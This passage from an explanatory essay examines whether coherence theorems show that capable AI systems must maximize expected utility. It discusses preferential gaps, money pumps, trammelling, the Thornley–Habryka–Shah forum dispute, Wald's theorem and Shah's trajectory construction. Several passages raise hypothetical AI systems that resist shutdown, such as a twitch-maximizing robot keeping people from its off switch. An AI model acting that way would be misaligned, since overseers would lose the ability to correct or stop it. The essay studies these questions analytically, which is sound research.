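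These proofs considerably weaken step 1 of the alignment argument, because they show that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies across a wide range of decisions. They do not show that such agents are easy to build or that training will produce them. The rule also requires the agent to remember what it could have had, or to carry out a stored plan. The searching chess program in the earlier example considers only the current position, so it could not follow the rule without changes.

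### Swapping in whichever direction completes the pump

Gustafsson's separability condition would forbid these rules. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer get the egg without a penalty, so on his view that option should not affect whether taking the egg minus a dollar is rational. If taking it would be permissible for an agent that had only ever had the choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar, it is permissible here. An agent with a gap in its preferences may therefore take each step of a sure loss, which is never permissible for an agent with complete preferences. If the agent ranked the egg and the album equally, it would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar and would refuse the second swap.

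Condemning gaps on this basis requires two further judgments. The first is that permitting a sure loss is a fault even if the agent never incurs it. The second is that separability applies to gaps, and the case for this is weaker than the case for applying it to Allais's gambles. The resolute gambler in the previous section has to give up a certain million dollars that she now prefers, whereas the agent holding the album can refuse the swap without giving up anything it prefers. The past therefore only settles a choice that the agent's preferences leave open.

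Yudkowsky replied more bluntly in the discussion of Thornley's argument. He said that whenever an agent cannot compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object, since it has no preference. This works against an agent that accepts any trade unless it prefers what it already has. An exploiter could alternate between taking a dollar off the egg and a dollar off the album until the agent ran out of money. It also works, more slowly, against an agent that decides each swap with a new coin toss. That agent accepts both swaps in the souring pump a quarter of the time, and loses a dollar when it does.

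An agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses exactly the swap that would cost it a dollar. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of behavior that is incoherent but not dominated. He compared agents with gaps in their preferences to a rock, which loses nothing because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that a rock could be represented as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete, and that there was no limit on how powerful his agent could be.

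If someone runs the souring pump on many fresh copies of the agent, some will end up with the egg and some with the album, but none with the egg minus a dollar. If we add a dollar to the egg at the start and change nothing else, some copies may still end up with the album. No fixed utility function over these final outcomes fits that behavior, and no copy has paid for something it could have kept for free.

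Another participant objected that the agent in such examples is only slightly different from an expected utility maximizer. He added that it must know the offers, reason backward and follow a special rule, while an agent with complete preferences needs none of these to avoid this particular pump. Thornley accepted this but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may behave quite differently from a maximizer. He also thought it could well be true that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it, will get something very close to a maximizer. He was mainly disputing the claim that a capable agent with gaps would *later* lose them because of money pumps.

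### Does memory complete the preferences?

The agent that holds the album refuses the egg minus a dollar every time. An observer who saw only these refusals would conclude that it prefers the album. After enough choices like this, its past choices might determine how it chooses between every pair of options, and it would then behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this possibility *trammelling*.

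He answers that the argument confuses what an agent does with what it must do. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once it starts toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have started toward the water, so its walk does not show that it prefers hay. An agent that knows which decisions it may face picks a plan at the start that covers them all, and its later behavior is predictable because of that free choice.

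A commenter on Petersen's post argued that this moves the trammelling to the first moment instead of preventing it. The agent arbitrarily picks one of its permissible plans and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Anyone who later wants to influence the agent, for example by switching it off, will face the behavior that followed that choice, and it may not help them that the agent could have chosen differently.

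This is a good objection if the agent makes a single plan for its whole existence, but an agent that starts afresh with each task regains its free choice each time.

Petersen accepts that real trammelling can occur when the agent meets possibilities it had never considered. Suppose it gives up the egg for the album, expecting no further trades, and then discovers that it can swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. None of its plans covered this trade. If it refuses to take anything worse than what it gave up, it must keep the album, despite the gap in its preferences between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

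He proves limits on trammelling. If growing awareness reveals new decisions but no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If it does reveal new outcomes, the agent remains free to choose among outcomes it cannot compare, as long as it doesn't strictly prefer any other outcome to any of them. He then considers outcomes that fall into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class and none across classes. The agent stays free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many decisions it faces.

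This last result requires comparability to be transitive, so that outcomes divide into separate classes. The egg and the album don't meet that condition, because the agent can compare the egg with the egg plus $60, and the egg plus $60 with the album, but not the egg with the album. The condition fails in this way whenever a large enough payment closes a gap. The result therefore suits agents whose gaps no payment could close. People seldom have gaps like that, though a designer might build a machine that does.

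### A contract about pizza

The most developed argument that agents will get rid of gaps in their own preferences comes from Wentworth, who had earlier defended such gaps. In a 2019 post, he argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole doesn't maximize any utility function. He proposed treating any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. The multi-utility representation has the same structure, with one subagent for each function in the set.

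The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that committees of this kind waste opportunities. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain the argument using an example in which two friends, John and David, share a pizza.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

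John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for a random one, and they swap only if both prefer the new topping. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The pair would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Such a contract could leave one of them worse off if it made anchovy much more or much less common, so they agree to drop each veto only with some probability, chosen to keep anchovy exactly as common as before.

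If John and David start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. A single random draw when they sign decides whether David does.

| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
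| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. If no three options are related this way, the gaps behave like ties and a utility function represents the preferences. A system that can bind or modify itself therefore has a reason to keep completing its preferences until it is a utility maximizer. They add that if a single utility function cannot summarize a real market, as most economists hold, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

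They present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That would make sense if a designer or a training process adjusted the preferences beforehand, but it is odd for a single agent. The argument also assumes the friends expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no probabilities both find attractive, although they could gain from betting with each other.

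Thornley objects that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the preference gaps. The friends judge each trade by itself, which is also why an agent that follows this rule misses the extra dollar in the sweetening pump. An agent that compared whole policies, as Petersen's rule requires, could foresee a policy that was better for both subagents, so it would never follow the vetoes and would have nothing to gain from a contract.

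This reply succeeds against the claim that agents with gaps must pursue dominated strategies or change their preferences. But part of the argument still holds, because comparing options in pairs can miss losses that appear once the agent can also choose lotteries. Suppose a third treasure, a violin, has a utility of 70 under both u₁ and u₂. The agent has gaps between the violin and the egg and between the violin and the album. But tossing a coin for the egg or the album has an expected utility of 75 under both functions, so an agent that can toss coins should never take the violin when all three are on offer.

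More generally, if an agent has finitely many plans and utility functions and can choose among its plans at random, a plan is undominated only if it maximizes some weighted average of the utility functions. The egg and the album both do this when the weights are equal, while no weights make the violin optimal. So whenever such an agent chooses an undominated plan, an expected utility maximizer with suitable weights could have chosen the same one.

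Unlike an expected utility maximizer, the agent need not use the same weights on every occasion. It can take the album today and the egg tomorrow, and adding a dollar to either need not change its choice. A maximizer could vary like this only if it were indifferent between them, and then it would choose whichever came with an added dollar. How useful this difference is to a designer depends on how often the agent starts afresh and whether its training rewards it for settling on one set of weights.

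## The dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

Step 1 of the alignment argument holds that an agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Many writers present this as a proven mathematical result. In February 2023 Thornley published *There are no coherence theorems* on two online forums, arguing that nobody has proved it and that the theorems these writers cite establish other things. The post drew more than a hundred comments. The dispute was partly about the phrase "coherence theorem" and partly about how much of step 1 is mathematics rather than a prediction about machines.

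### Thornley's claim

Thornley counts a result as a coherence theorem only if it shows that every agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In his view, money-pump arguments do not qualify because they rely on possibly false assumptions about how agents choose.

The word "liable" makes this a weak claim. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, at first thought Thornley was attacking the stronger claim that every advanced AI will be an exact expected utility maximizer. He objected that nobody believes this, since a powerful AI could satisfy the VNM axioms everywhere except in one trivial case that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation, however unlikely. His counterexample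 is an agent that has gaps in its preferences and remembers what it has turned down.

Thornley supported his definition with quotations from more than a dozen texts. Some of the quoted writers reject the alignment argument at a later step but still grant the first premise. The oldest text is Omohundro's 2007 paper, which presents its argument about lotteries as a simpler version of one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. Thornley points out that Green assumed all the other VNM axioms to argue for independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for it.

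### The theorems that alignment writers cite

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves | Does it concern dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | A utility function represents the preferences | No |
| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results are complete and transitive and satisfy further axioms | A probability distribution and a utility function together represent them | No |
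| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions are complete and transitive and satisfy further axioms | Probabilities and utilities together represent them | No |
| Dutch book, for beliefs at one time | The agent will buy or sell any bet at the price its degrees of belief imply | A bookie can guarantee it a loss exactly when those degrees break the laws of probability | Yes, but it constrains only beliefs |
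| Dutch book, for changes of belief | The same, and the bookie knows how the agent will respond to evidence | A bookie can guarantee it a loss exactly when it updates by any rule except conditional probability | Yes, but it constrains only beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief are numbers that obey certain consistency rules | They are probabilities on some scale | No |
| Complete class (Wald) | Every result has a known utility in every possible state of the world | A rule is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no state | Yes, but it starts from utilities |

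Savage's theorem covers cases where the probabilities are not given. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short explainer, describes it as a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in which the result of an act depends on an unknown state of the world. Suppose someone would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if it stays dry. Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely than not. With enough such comparisons, he can recover a complete set of probabilities from her preferences.

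Savage's axioms also go beyond what expected utility maximization requires. Under one of them, the possible states of the world must be endlessly divisible. An agent that cares only about a single coin toss violates that axiom, even if it maximizes expected utility. So violating the axioms does not reliably show that an agent lacks a utility function, let alone that it will lose anything.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked with preferences over propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I carry an umbrella". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Using propositions removes Savage's division between acts, states and outcomes, but Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem has the same form as his and assumes completeness.

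Dutch book arguments do involve losses. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance will buy a pair of bets that lose money however the coin lands. A second kind of Dutch book causes losses for an agent that changes its mind in the wrong way. An example is a bettor who thinks that the barometer has an even chance of falling tonight and that rain has a 60% chance if it falls, but who would raise his estimate of rain only to 50% on seeing it fall.

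1. A bookie sells him a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. It costs $60, with a refund if the barometer does not fall.
2. They also make an even-money bet of $5, which the bettor wins if the barometer falls.
3. If the barometer falls, the bookie buys the ticket back for $50, which the bettor now considers a fair price.

The bettor loses $5 whether or not the barometer falls. If it falls, he loses $10 on the ticket and wins $5 on the side bet. If it doesn't, he gets his refund on the ticket and loses $5 on the side bet.

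The Dutch book theorem is a real theorem about avoidable loss, but it concerns beliefs, not preferences. A customer with circular preferences among pizzas might still have coherent probabilities about everything. She would then be immune to Dutch books, even though no utility function could represent her preferences.

The physicist Richard Cox proved a theorem about probability that does not involve betting. He supposed that a reasoner assigns each statement a number for its plausibility, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. Under some technical conditions, these numbers must be probabilities, possibly on a different scale. The theorem applies even to a reasoner with no preferences.

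### The complete class theorem, worked through

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay pointed to Wald's theorem as the real argument behind its examples, and the theorem comes closest to step 1. It concerns rules for acting under uncertainty. For example, a farmer must choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. The payoffs below are in units of utility, and p is the probability of a wet year.

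| Rule | Wet year | Dry year | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| Plant millet | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p |
| Grow hay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between rice and millet | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neither rice nor millet dominates hay, because each does worse than hay in one kind of year. Tossing a coin to choose between rice and millet does dominate hay, because it averages 2 whatever the weather, compared with 1 for hay.

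No probability of rain makes hay the best choice either. Hay beats rice only if p is below 1/4, and it beats millet only if p is above 3/4, so it never beats both. By the theorem, these two defects always go together. If hay paid 3 in both kinds of year, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for any p from 1/4 to 3/4. In Wald's full setting, a rule can also depend on evidence. One such rule is to plant rice only if the river is high in spring.

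The theorem therefore derives a set of probabilities from the absence of dominated choices, but it takes the utilities in the table as given. Suppose the payoffs were tons of food, and a farmer with no food would starve. She might assign a utility of 0 to no food, 1 to one ton and 1.5 to four tons. The coin toss is then worth only 0.75 in each kind of year, so it no longer dominates hay, and hay is the best choice whenever p lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Whether growing hay is a mistake depends on how she ranks lotteries over harvests, and treating an even chance of 4 and 0 as worth 2 assumes that she already ranks them by expected utility.

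The table also assumes completeness. Each cell contains one number, so any two results in the same kind of year are comparable. If one rule yielded the Fabergé egg and another the wedding album, single numbers could not represent the preferences of an agent with a preferential gap between them. A modeler could give each result two utilities, as in the multi-utility representation, but then, by the result at the end of the previous section, no single utility maximizer need match all of the agent's choices.

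Wentworth, who argues that coherence theorems are useful, describes this one in much the same way. He starts with an agent that has a fixed utility function and performs as well as it can across several possible worlds, then derives its probabilities from the trade-offs it makes between those worlds.

### The quarrel over the definition

Habryka's main complaint was that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so that no theorem qualified. The theorems in question are real, Habryka wrote, and plainly relevant to whether an agent is coherent. He compared the post to an imaginary one called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions. His assumptions do not always hold, but it would be odd to conclude that his theorem does not exist, or that everyone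 who cites it has made an error.

Another participant thought the comparison helped Thornley. Approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, falls outside Arrow's theorem because it does not use rankings. If someone cited Arrow to show that every large election must be badly defective, it would be fair to object that some elections need not meet his assumptions. Habryka replied that he had picked Arrow's theorem because it has such holes. He welcomed posts about the holes and disliked only Thornley's title and the accusation of error.

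Thornley replied that people may use "coherence theorem" for whatever they like, but calling VNM a coherence theorem leaves step 1 unproved. People still use the term loosely. The main text of the 2026 explainer classes VNM and Savage as representation theorems, and a footnote adds that they are also coherence theorems if the term covers everything that links rationality axioms to expected utility and probability. This usage is reasonable as long as nobody cites such a theorem as proof of step 1.

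A second group of critics defended Yudkowsky's own wording. He had described coherence theorems as showing that an agent that avoids shooting itself in the foot, in some sense X, will look coherent in a matching sense Y. The critics said this was always a rough category that requires judgment about what counts as shooting itself in the foot. Thornley replied that no choice of X and Y gives a true theorem that implies step 1, and trying specific choices supports him.

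| X: the agent never… | Y: so we can view it as having… | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| accepts bets that lose money however things turn out | beliefs that obey the laws of probability | Yes, if it buys and sells bets at a single price |
| pays to go around a circle of trades | no circular preferences | Yes, if it accepts each trade it prefers |
| picks a dominated rule, given utilities for every result | probabilities for which its rule is best | Yes, if it can also randomize |
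| pursues any dominated strategy at all | preferences that maximize expected utility | No, since some agents with gaps are counterexamples |

The AI researcher Rohin Shah produced a small theorem of the second kind to show that such theorems exist. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, with a negative price if it would have to be paid to switch, and suppose no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay $1 to go from the first world to the second and $2 to go from the second to the third, then it must demand at least $3 to go back to the first. Otherwise it would lose money on the round trip.

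Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it proves only that the agent's preferences are not cyclic. Shah had already said that the setup assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch can compare every pair of worlds.

The two also argued about whether theorems have assumptions. Shah said that every theorem has the form "suppose X, then Y", so Thornley could not fault money-pump arguments for needing premises. Thornley replied that a theorem is true whether or not X holds. "If James is a bachelor, James is unmarried" does not assume that James is a bachelor. But this distinction makes little difference, because a money-pump argument can be rewritten as a theorem by putting its premises after "if". The premises still have to be true of AI systems before anyone can apply the conclusion to them.

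By the end of their exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed that the complete class theorem implies that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They disagreed about whether leaving out "with complete and transitive preferences" was a serious mistake. Shah thought it was ordinary shorthand, since nobody lists every condition when putting a theorem into English. He would have preferred writers to stress that an AI must have goals in the first place, a point he had made years earlier. Thornley thought the omission was serious because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the alignment argument is supposed to establish.

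Thornley has the stronger argument. A carpenter can leave "on a flat surface" out of the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but not when using the rule to prove that a surface is flat. Step 3 concludes that advanced AI systems will satisfy all the VNM axioms, including completeness, so a theorem that assumes completeness cannot support that conclusion.

### Many theorems, one shared assumption

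Yudkowsky rested his case on many theorems, which he described as "spotlights" that all shine on the same mathematical structure. He thought expected utility was the only structure with such a family of results behind it. Wentworth similarly thinks expected utility is justified because a wide variety of theorems, and some empirical results, point in a similar direction. He thinks the "real" coherence theorem has yet to be discovered, and guesses that it would treat a system as a market of utility maximizers rather than a single one.

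Thornley has written that there may be good reasons other than coherence arguments to expect AI systems trained in the usual way to be representable as expected utility maximizers. He objects to writers presenting the theorems as if they had already settled the question.

But the theorems in the first table all assume some form of completeness, so their agreement is not strong evidence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey list it as an axiom. Wald's theorem requires a single utility for each outcome. Cox gives each statement a single number, so any two statements are comparable in plausibility. Dutch book arguments assume one price at which the agent will both buy and sell.

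The last assumption matters when a bettor's buying and selling prices differ. Suppose he will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads or on tails, and will sell either ticket for 60 cents or more. If a bookie sells him both tickets, he pays 80 cents and collects $1. If the bookie buys both, he receives $1.20 and pays out $1. Nobody can guarantee him a loss, although his prices do not fit any single probability for heads. He is like an agent with a gap between the egg and the album.

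Together, the theorems make a good case that an agent with complete rankings should weigh outcomes by their probabilities if it is to avoid waste. They do not give several independent reasons to expect complete rankings. A defender has to find those reasons outside this family of theorems, in money pumps or in how AI systems are trained.

### Supplying the missing axiom

Yudkowsky replied directly to Thornley by proposing to combine Wald's complete class theorem with two of the money pumps already described, the one for circular preferences and the one that swaps goods the agent can't compare. He wrote that the result is at least one coherence theorem.

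A theorem that agents with preferential gaps lose money would be true if it assumed that an agent accepts every swap it has no preference against. But the agent in Thornley's counterexample, described in the previous section, refuses some of those swaps. Most of the disagreement is over whether machines will behave as the theorem assumes.

In the discussion, Gustafsson defended a premise of this kind. He said Thornley's rule was a form of resolute choice that his book had already criticized, since an agent has no reason to let an option it has given up affect its choice. He added that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the rule, since an agent could avoid them equally well by completing its preferences.

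Thornley replied that Gustafsson's separability condition is about which choices are rational, whereas the alignment argument needs advanced AI systems to *in fact* choose without regard to parts of the decision that are no longer reachable. Thornley was willing to grant that an agent might have no reason to follow his rule, since he needed only the claim that a capable machine might follow it. He also observed that most people take the past into account when they choose. Gustafsson answered that most people may be irrational, which defends the condition as a standard of rationality but doesn't support the prediction about AI systems. If a rational agent must have complete preferences and a capable one need not, then step 1 fails as a claim about capable agents.

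Habryka raised a practical version of the objection. He asked for a concrete situation, one that did not seem very dumb, in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system had incomplete preferences. Another participant gave three examples. Fully ranking all possible trades might take the system more computing than it is worth. The system might learn to imitate human values, which are themselves incomplete. Or its designers might train it to keep whatever it has in circumstances unlike its training.

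The first two are plausible but do not show that the system would avoid dominated strategies. The third closely resembles the rule of trading only for a strict improvement, so the system could miss an extra dollar by declining an unfamiliar swap that would have led to it. Designers might accept that loss for the sake of caution, and the system could still be useful, which is what Habryka asked for.

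Others thought completeness needed no defense because any observable behavior is consistent with complete preferences. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Lucius argued that decision theory treats an agent as a black box and considers only its choices. On this view, if a machine remembers what it has turned down and chooses accordingly, its choices will look like those of an agent with complete preferences.

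Thornley replied with the example of a machine that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are over flavors, it is wasting money, and the coherence argument implies that it will change. If its preferences are over sequences of trades, it may be getting just what it wants, and nothing follows from the argument about its behavior. Predicting behavior therefore requires specifying what the preferences are about, and an observer can then detect violations of completeness without looking inside the machine. Thornley concedes that enough past choices would hide the gaps in the machine's preferences, as in the trammelling that Petersen discusses, but adds that this may take a very long time or never happen.

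One commenter instead asked what remains if the completeness axiom is dropped. He suggested that a set of utility functions could represent such an agent, provided that it never picks an option that is worse by all of them, and remarked that this would itself be a coherence theorem with a broader idea of expected utility. He did not know whether it was true. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok supplies the representation, and Petersen's results supply much of the protection against dominated strategies. A weaker step 1, that capable agents act on *one or several* utility functions, is therefore much easier to defend than the original. It is also less useful for predicting that a machine will resist shutdown, because several utility functions can leave open a choice that a single one would settle.

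### The 2024 question

In May 2023 a post titled "Let's look for coherence theorems" reported that a literature search had found no result that would settle the matter. In a June 2024 thread, one of fifteen listed on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, a user asked what these arguments actually prove about agentic behavior. He had read Yudkowsky's remark that people would understand utility only after working through many exercises, such as finding ways to extract money from an agent that does not maximize it, and he asked where to find such exercises. He also wondered why a post with well over a hundred comments had produced neither a detailed refutation nor any visible change in how people argued.

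Thornley wrote in the thread that in the year since his post nobody had disputed that the first premise is false as stated. He cautioned that AI systems trained in a standard way may still be representable as expected utility maximizers, and that systems that are not can still be dangerous. He cared about the point chiefly because researchers had neglected incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems under control, perhaps believing that systems with such preferences could not be competent.

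Wentworth thought some of Thornley's arguments were not quite right but said there is "an importantly correct claim close to his". The classic theorems start from a list of properties, and it is not obvious that a powerful agent must have them. A theorem that started from power instead would need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent, and he knew of no satisfactory one. His best candidate defines optimization as pushing the world into a small number of states, which he argues is equivalent to maximizing some expected utility. He acknowledged that this definition does not refer to an agent. He and David Lorell have since proved a toy theorem along related lines, which the next section discusses.

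He also separated waste from exploitation, in a thread about how coherence theorems differ from representation theorems. He and Lorell think of coherence as the absence of waste across a system's parts, or across its decisions at different times. A bacterium that uses energy badly loses it as heat, but a trader can't profit from that loss by offering the bacterium trades. Another participant answered that competitors may still profit over many generations by outgrowing it. A theorem about waste would cover more systems than one about exploitation by bookies, but it would have to specify what each system is trying not to waste. A powerful machine might also produce enormous resources and then use them carelessly.

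Real systems will not avoid waste perfectly, and Wentworth said he knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent. Another participant sketched one in the same thread. If no available rule improves on an agent's rule by more than some amount in *every* state, then for some assignment of probabilities to the states, the agent's rule is within that amount of the best expected utility. As in Wald's theorem, the agent must be able to randomize.

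For example, the coin toss beats the farmer's hay by 1 in both kinds of year, and no other mixture of crops beats hay by more than 1 in both. At even odds of a wet year, hay has an expected utility of 1 and the best choice has 2, so the shortfall is also 1. A crop with a utility of 1.9 in every year would fall only 0.1 short. An agent that wastes only a little is therefore close to some expected utility maximizer, which answers the objection that perfect coherence is unattainable. It does not answer Thornley's objection, because waste is measured in utility, and the agent needs a utility for every harvest before anyone can measure it.

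## Why any behaviour maximizes some utility function over trajectories

Even if defenders of step 1 are right about completeness, and capable AI systems can be represented as expected utility maximizers, step 4 of the alignment argument still requires that we can infer something about the systems' behaviour from this fact. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that we can infer nothing if outcomes are whole trajectories, because every possible behaviour then maximizes some utility function. Philosophers had encountered the same problem in the 1990s. The replies to Shah all restrict what a utility function can be about or how complicated it can be.

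### The construction

A *policy* specifies which action an agent takes after each possible history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy that never randomizes, we can define a utility function that equals 1 for every trajectory in which the agent always takes the action the policy specifies, and 0 for all other trajectories. The policy is optimal for this utility function.

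1. An agent that follows the policy always takes the policy's action, whatever the world does in response. Every trajectory it can produce has utility 1, so its expected utility is 1.
2. No trajectory has a utility above 1, so no other policy can have an expected utility above 1.
3. A policy with any chance of departing from the original has an expected utility below 1.

The proof works for any policy. Shah gave each action a score of 1 if it matches the policy and 0 if it does not. To compare the two versions, imagine a robot that twice presses either a left or a right button. Its policy is to press left first and then right, and it would press right the second time even if it had pressed right the first time.

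| Buttons pressed | Utility of the whole trajectory | Total when each action scores separately |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 0 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0 |

The robot presses left and then right, which is the best trajectory in both columns. The last column also fits what the robot would do if it slipped and pressed right first. Pressing right again would then give a total of 1, and pressing left would give 0.

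Scoring each action separately can reward departing from the policy when actions affect how long the robot keeps running. Suppose the policy presses left first, which switches the robot off, while pressing right first would let it continue for ten more presses. Following the policy earns 1 point, but departing from it once and then following it earns 10. Giving no points after the first departure fixes this.

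The same method works for the pizza customer who pays a cent for every swap and keeps cycling forever. After 300 swaps she has paid $3 and holds the mushroom slice she started with. If outcomes are slices and cents, her strategy is dominated, because she could have refused every offer and kept the $3. But we can instead treat whole sequences of trades as outcomes, and assign utility 1 to the sequence in which she accepts every offer and 0 to all others. Refusing the 301st offer would then give her a utility of 0, so she maximizes her utility by paying again.

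### Policies that randomize

Suppose the robot presses a button only once, and presses left with probability 70%. If left has the higher utility, the best policy is to always press left. If the two buttons have equal utility, pressing left with probability 70% is optimal, but so is every other policy.

A randomizing policy can never be the only optimal policy. Its expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the fixed policies it mixes, so it can be optimal only if each of those is optimal too. We can still make it one of the best policies by assigning 1 to every trajectory it might produce and 0 to the rest. But if a robot presses one button 70% of the time, no utility function over trajectories makes that percentage better than every other. If the robot might press any button at any time, every trajectory gets a 1, so the function ranks them all equally.

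An observer can handle random behaviour by counting the random numbers as part of the history. A robot that rolls a ten-sided die and presses left on 1 to 7 then follows a fixed policy, so the original construction applies. The observer can also wait to see what the robot does and then choose a utility function that fits. Such a function always exists, but nobody could have written it down beforehand. When someone asked Shah about a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, he answered that if it broke down, it must have been maximizing a utility function that assigned 1 to its breaking at that exact moment.

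### What follows from the construction

Shah's examples of systems without goals include a robot that just twitches. It maximizes a utility function over trajectories, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. A robot that maximizes its total amount of twitching, by contrast, has a reason to prevent breakdowns and keep people away from its off switch. Both robots can be represented as expected utility maximizers, so an observer cannot predict from this fact alone which one will resist shutdown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence.

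Shah also considered a universe without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything perfectly. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has almost no content there, because without real lotteries its axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. But an AI system that would be dangerous in our universe would presumably be dangerous in that one too. The danger must therefore come from which outcomes the system ranks highly, which the theorem does not address.

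The theorem is useful because it compresses information. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice. If outcomes are trajectories, a robot that presses one of two buttons 300 times has 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The only short way to state the utility function in Shah's construction is "1 if the actions match the policy", which an observer can check only by already knowing the policy.

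This does not show that AI systems will lack goals, or that no argument could show they will have them. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expected a system that maximizes an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because a function short enough to write down is probably simple. He concluded that the coherence argument needs a further premise about how people build AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, looks for that premise in the pressure on systems to become more coherent. A later section examines this proposal.

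One reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who claimed that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. The construction doesn't refute this claim, but step 4 requires the converse, an inference from utility functions to goals.

### Maurice's holidays

John Broome raised the same problem in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, using the holidaymaker mentioned earlier, whom he calls Maurice. Maurice, who thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could be mountaineering, has circular preferences if there are three outcomes. They are transitive if there are four:

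home when the alternative was Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home when the alternative was mountaineering

Economists and philosophers often defend transitivity by describing outcomes more finely in this way. Filipović criticizes such defenses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Broome objected that the method works for any preferences, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. The two versions of staying home can never be options in the same choice, so nothing Maurice chooses could show how he ranks them.

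Broome considered two ways to make transitivity a substantive requirement again. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If fear of looking like a coward is not a good reason for a preference, staying home is a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are circular. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes when there is no good reason to prefer one. Maurice must then rank the two versions of staying home equally, so he cannot consistently rank Rome and mountaineering between them.

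Both remedies depend on a judgment about which reasons are good. Broome used this against philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who hold that preferences can have any content as long as they are consistent. He argued that if these philosophers reject such judgments, consistency does not restrict anyone's actual choices.

In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view with a test that doesn't judge Maurice's reasons. We ask Maurice whether he cares which trip he turned down to stay home. His circular preferences are irrational if he simply hadn't noticed the circle, but not if he cares about that difference. After publishing his own argument, Shah read Dreier's paper and wrote that it contained basically all the same technical content.

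Dreier's test uses more than choices, and it has to. Imagine a woman who makes the same three choices as Maurice for another reason. She loves Rome, likes mountains and finds staying home dull, but a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed home instead. Her ranking is

Rome when the alternative was mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome when the alternative was home

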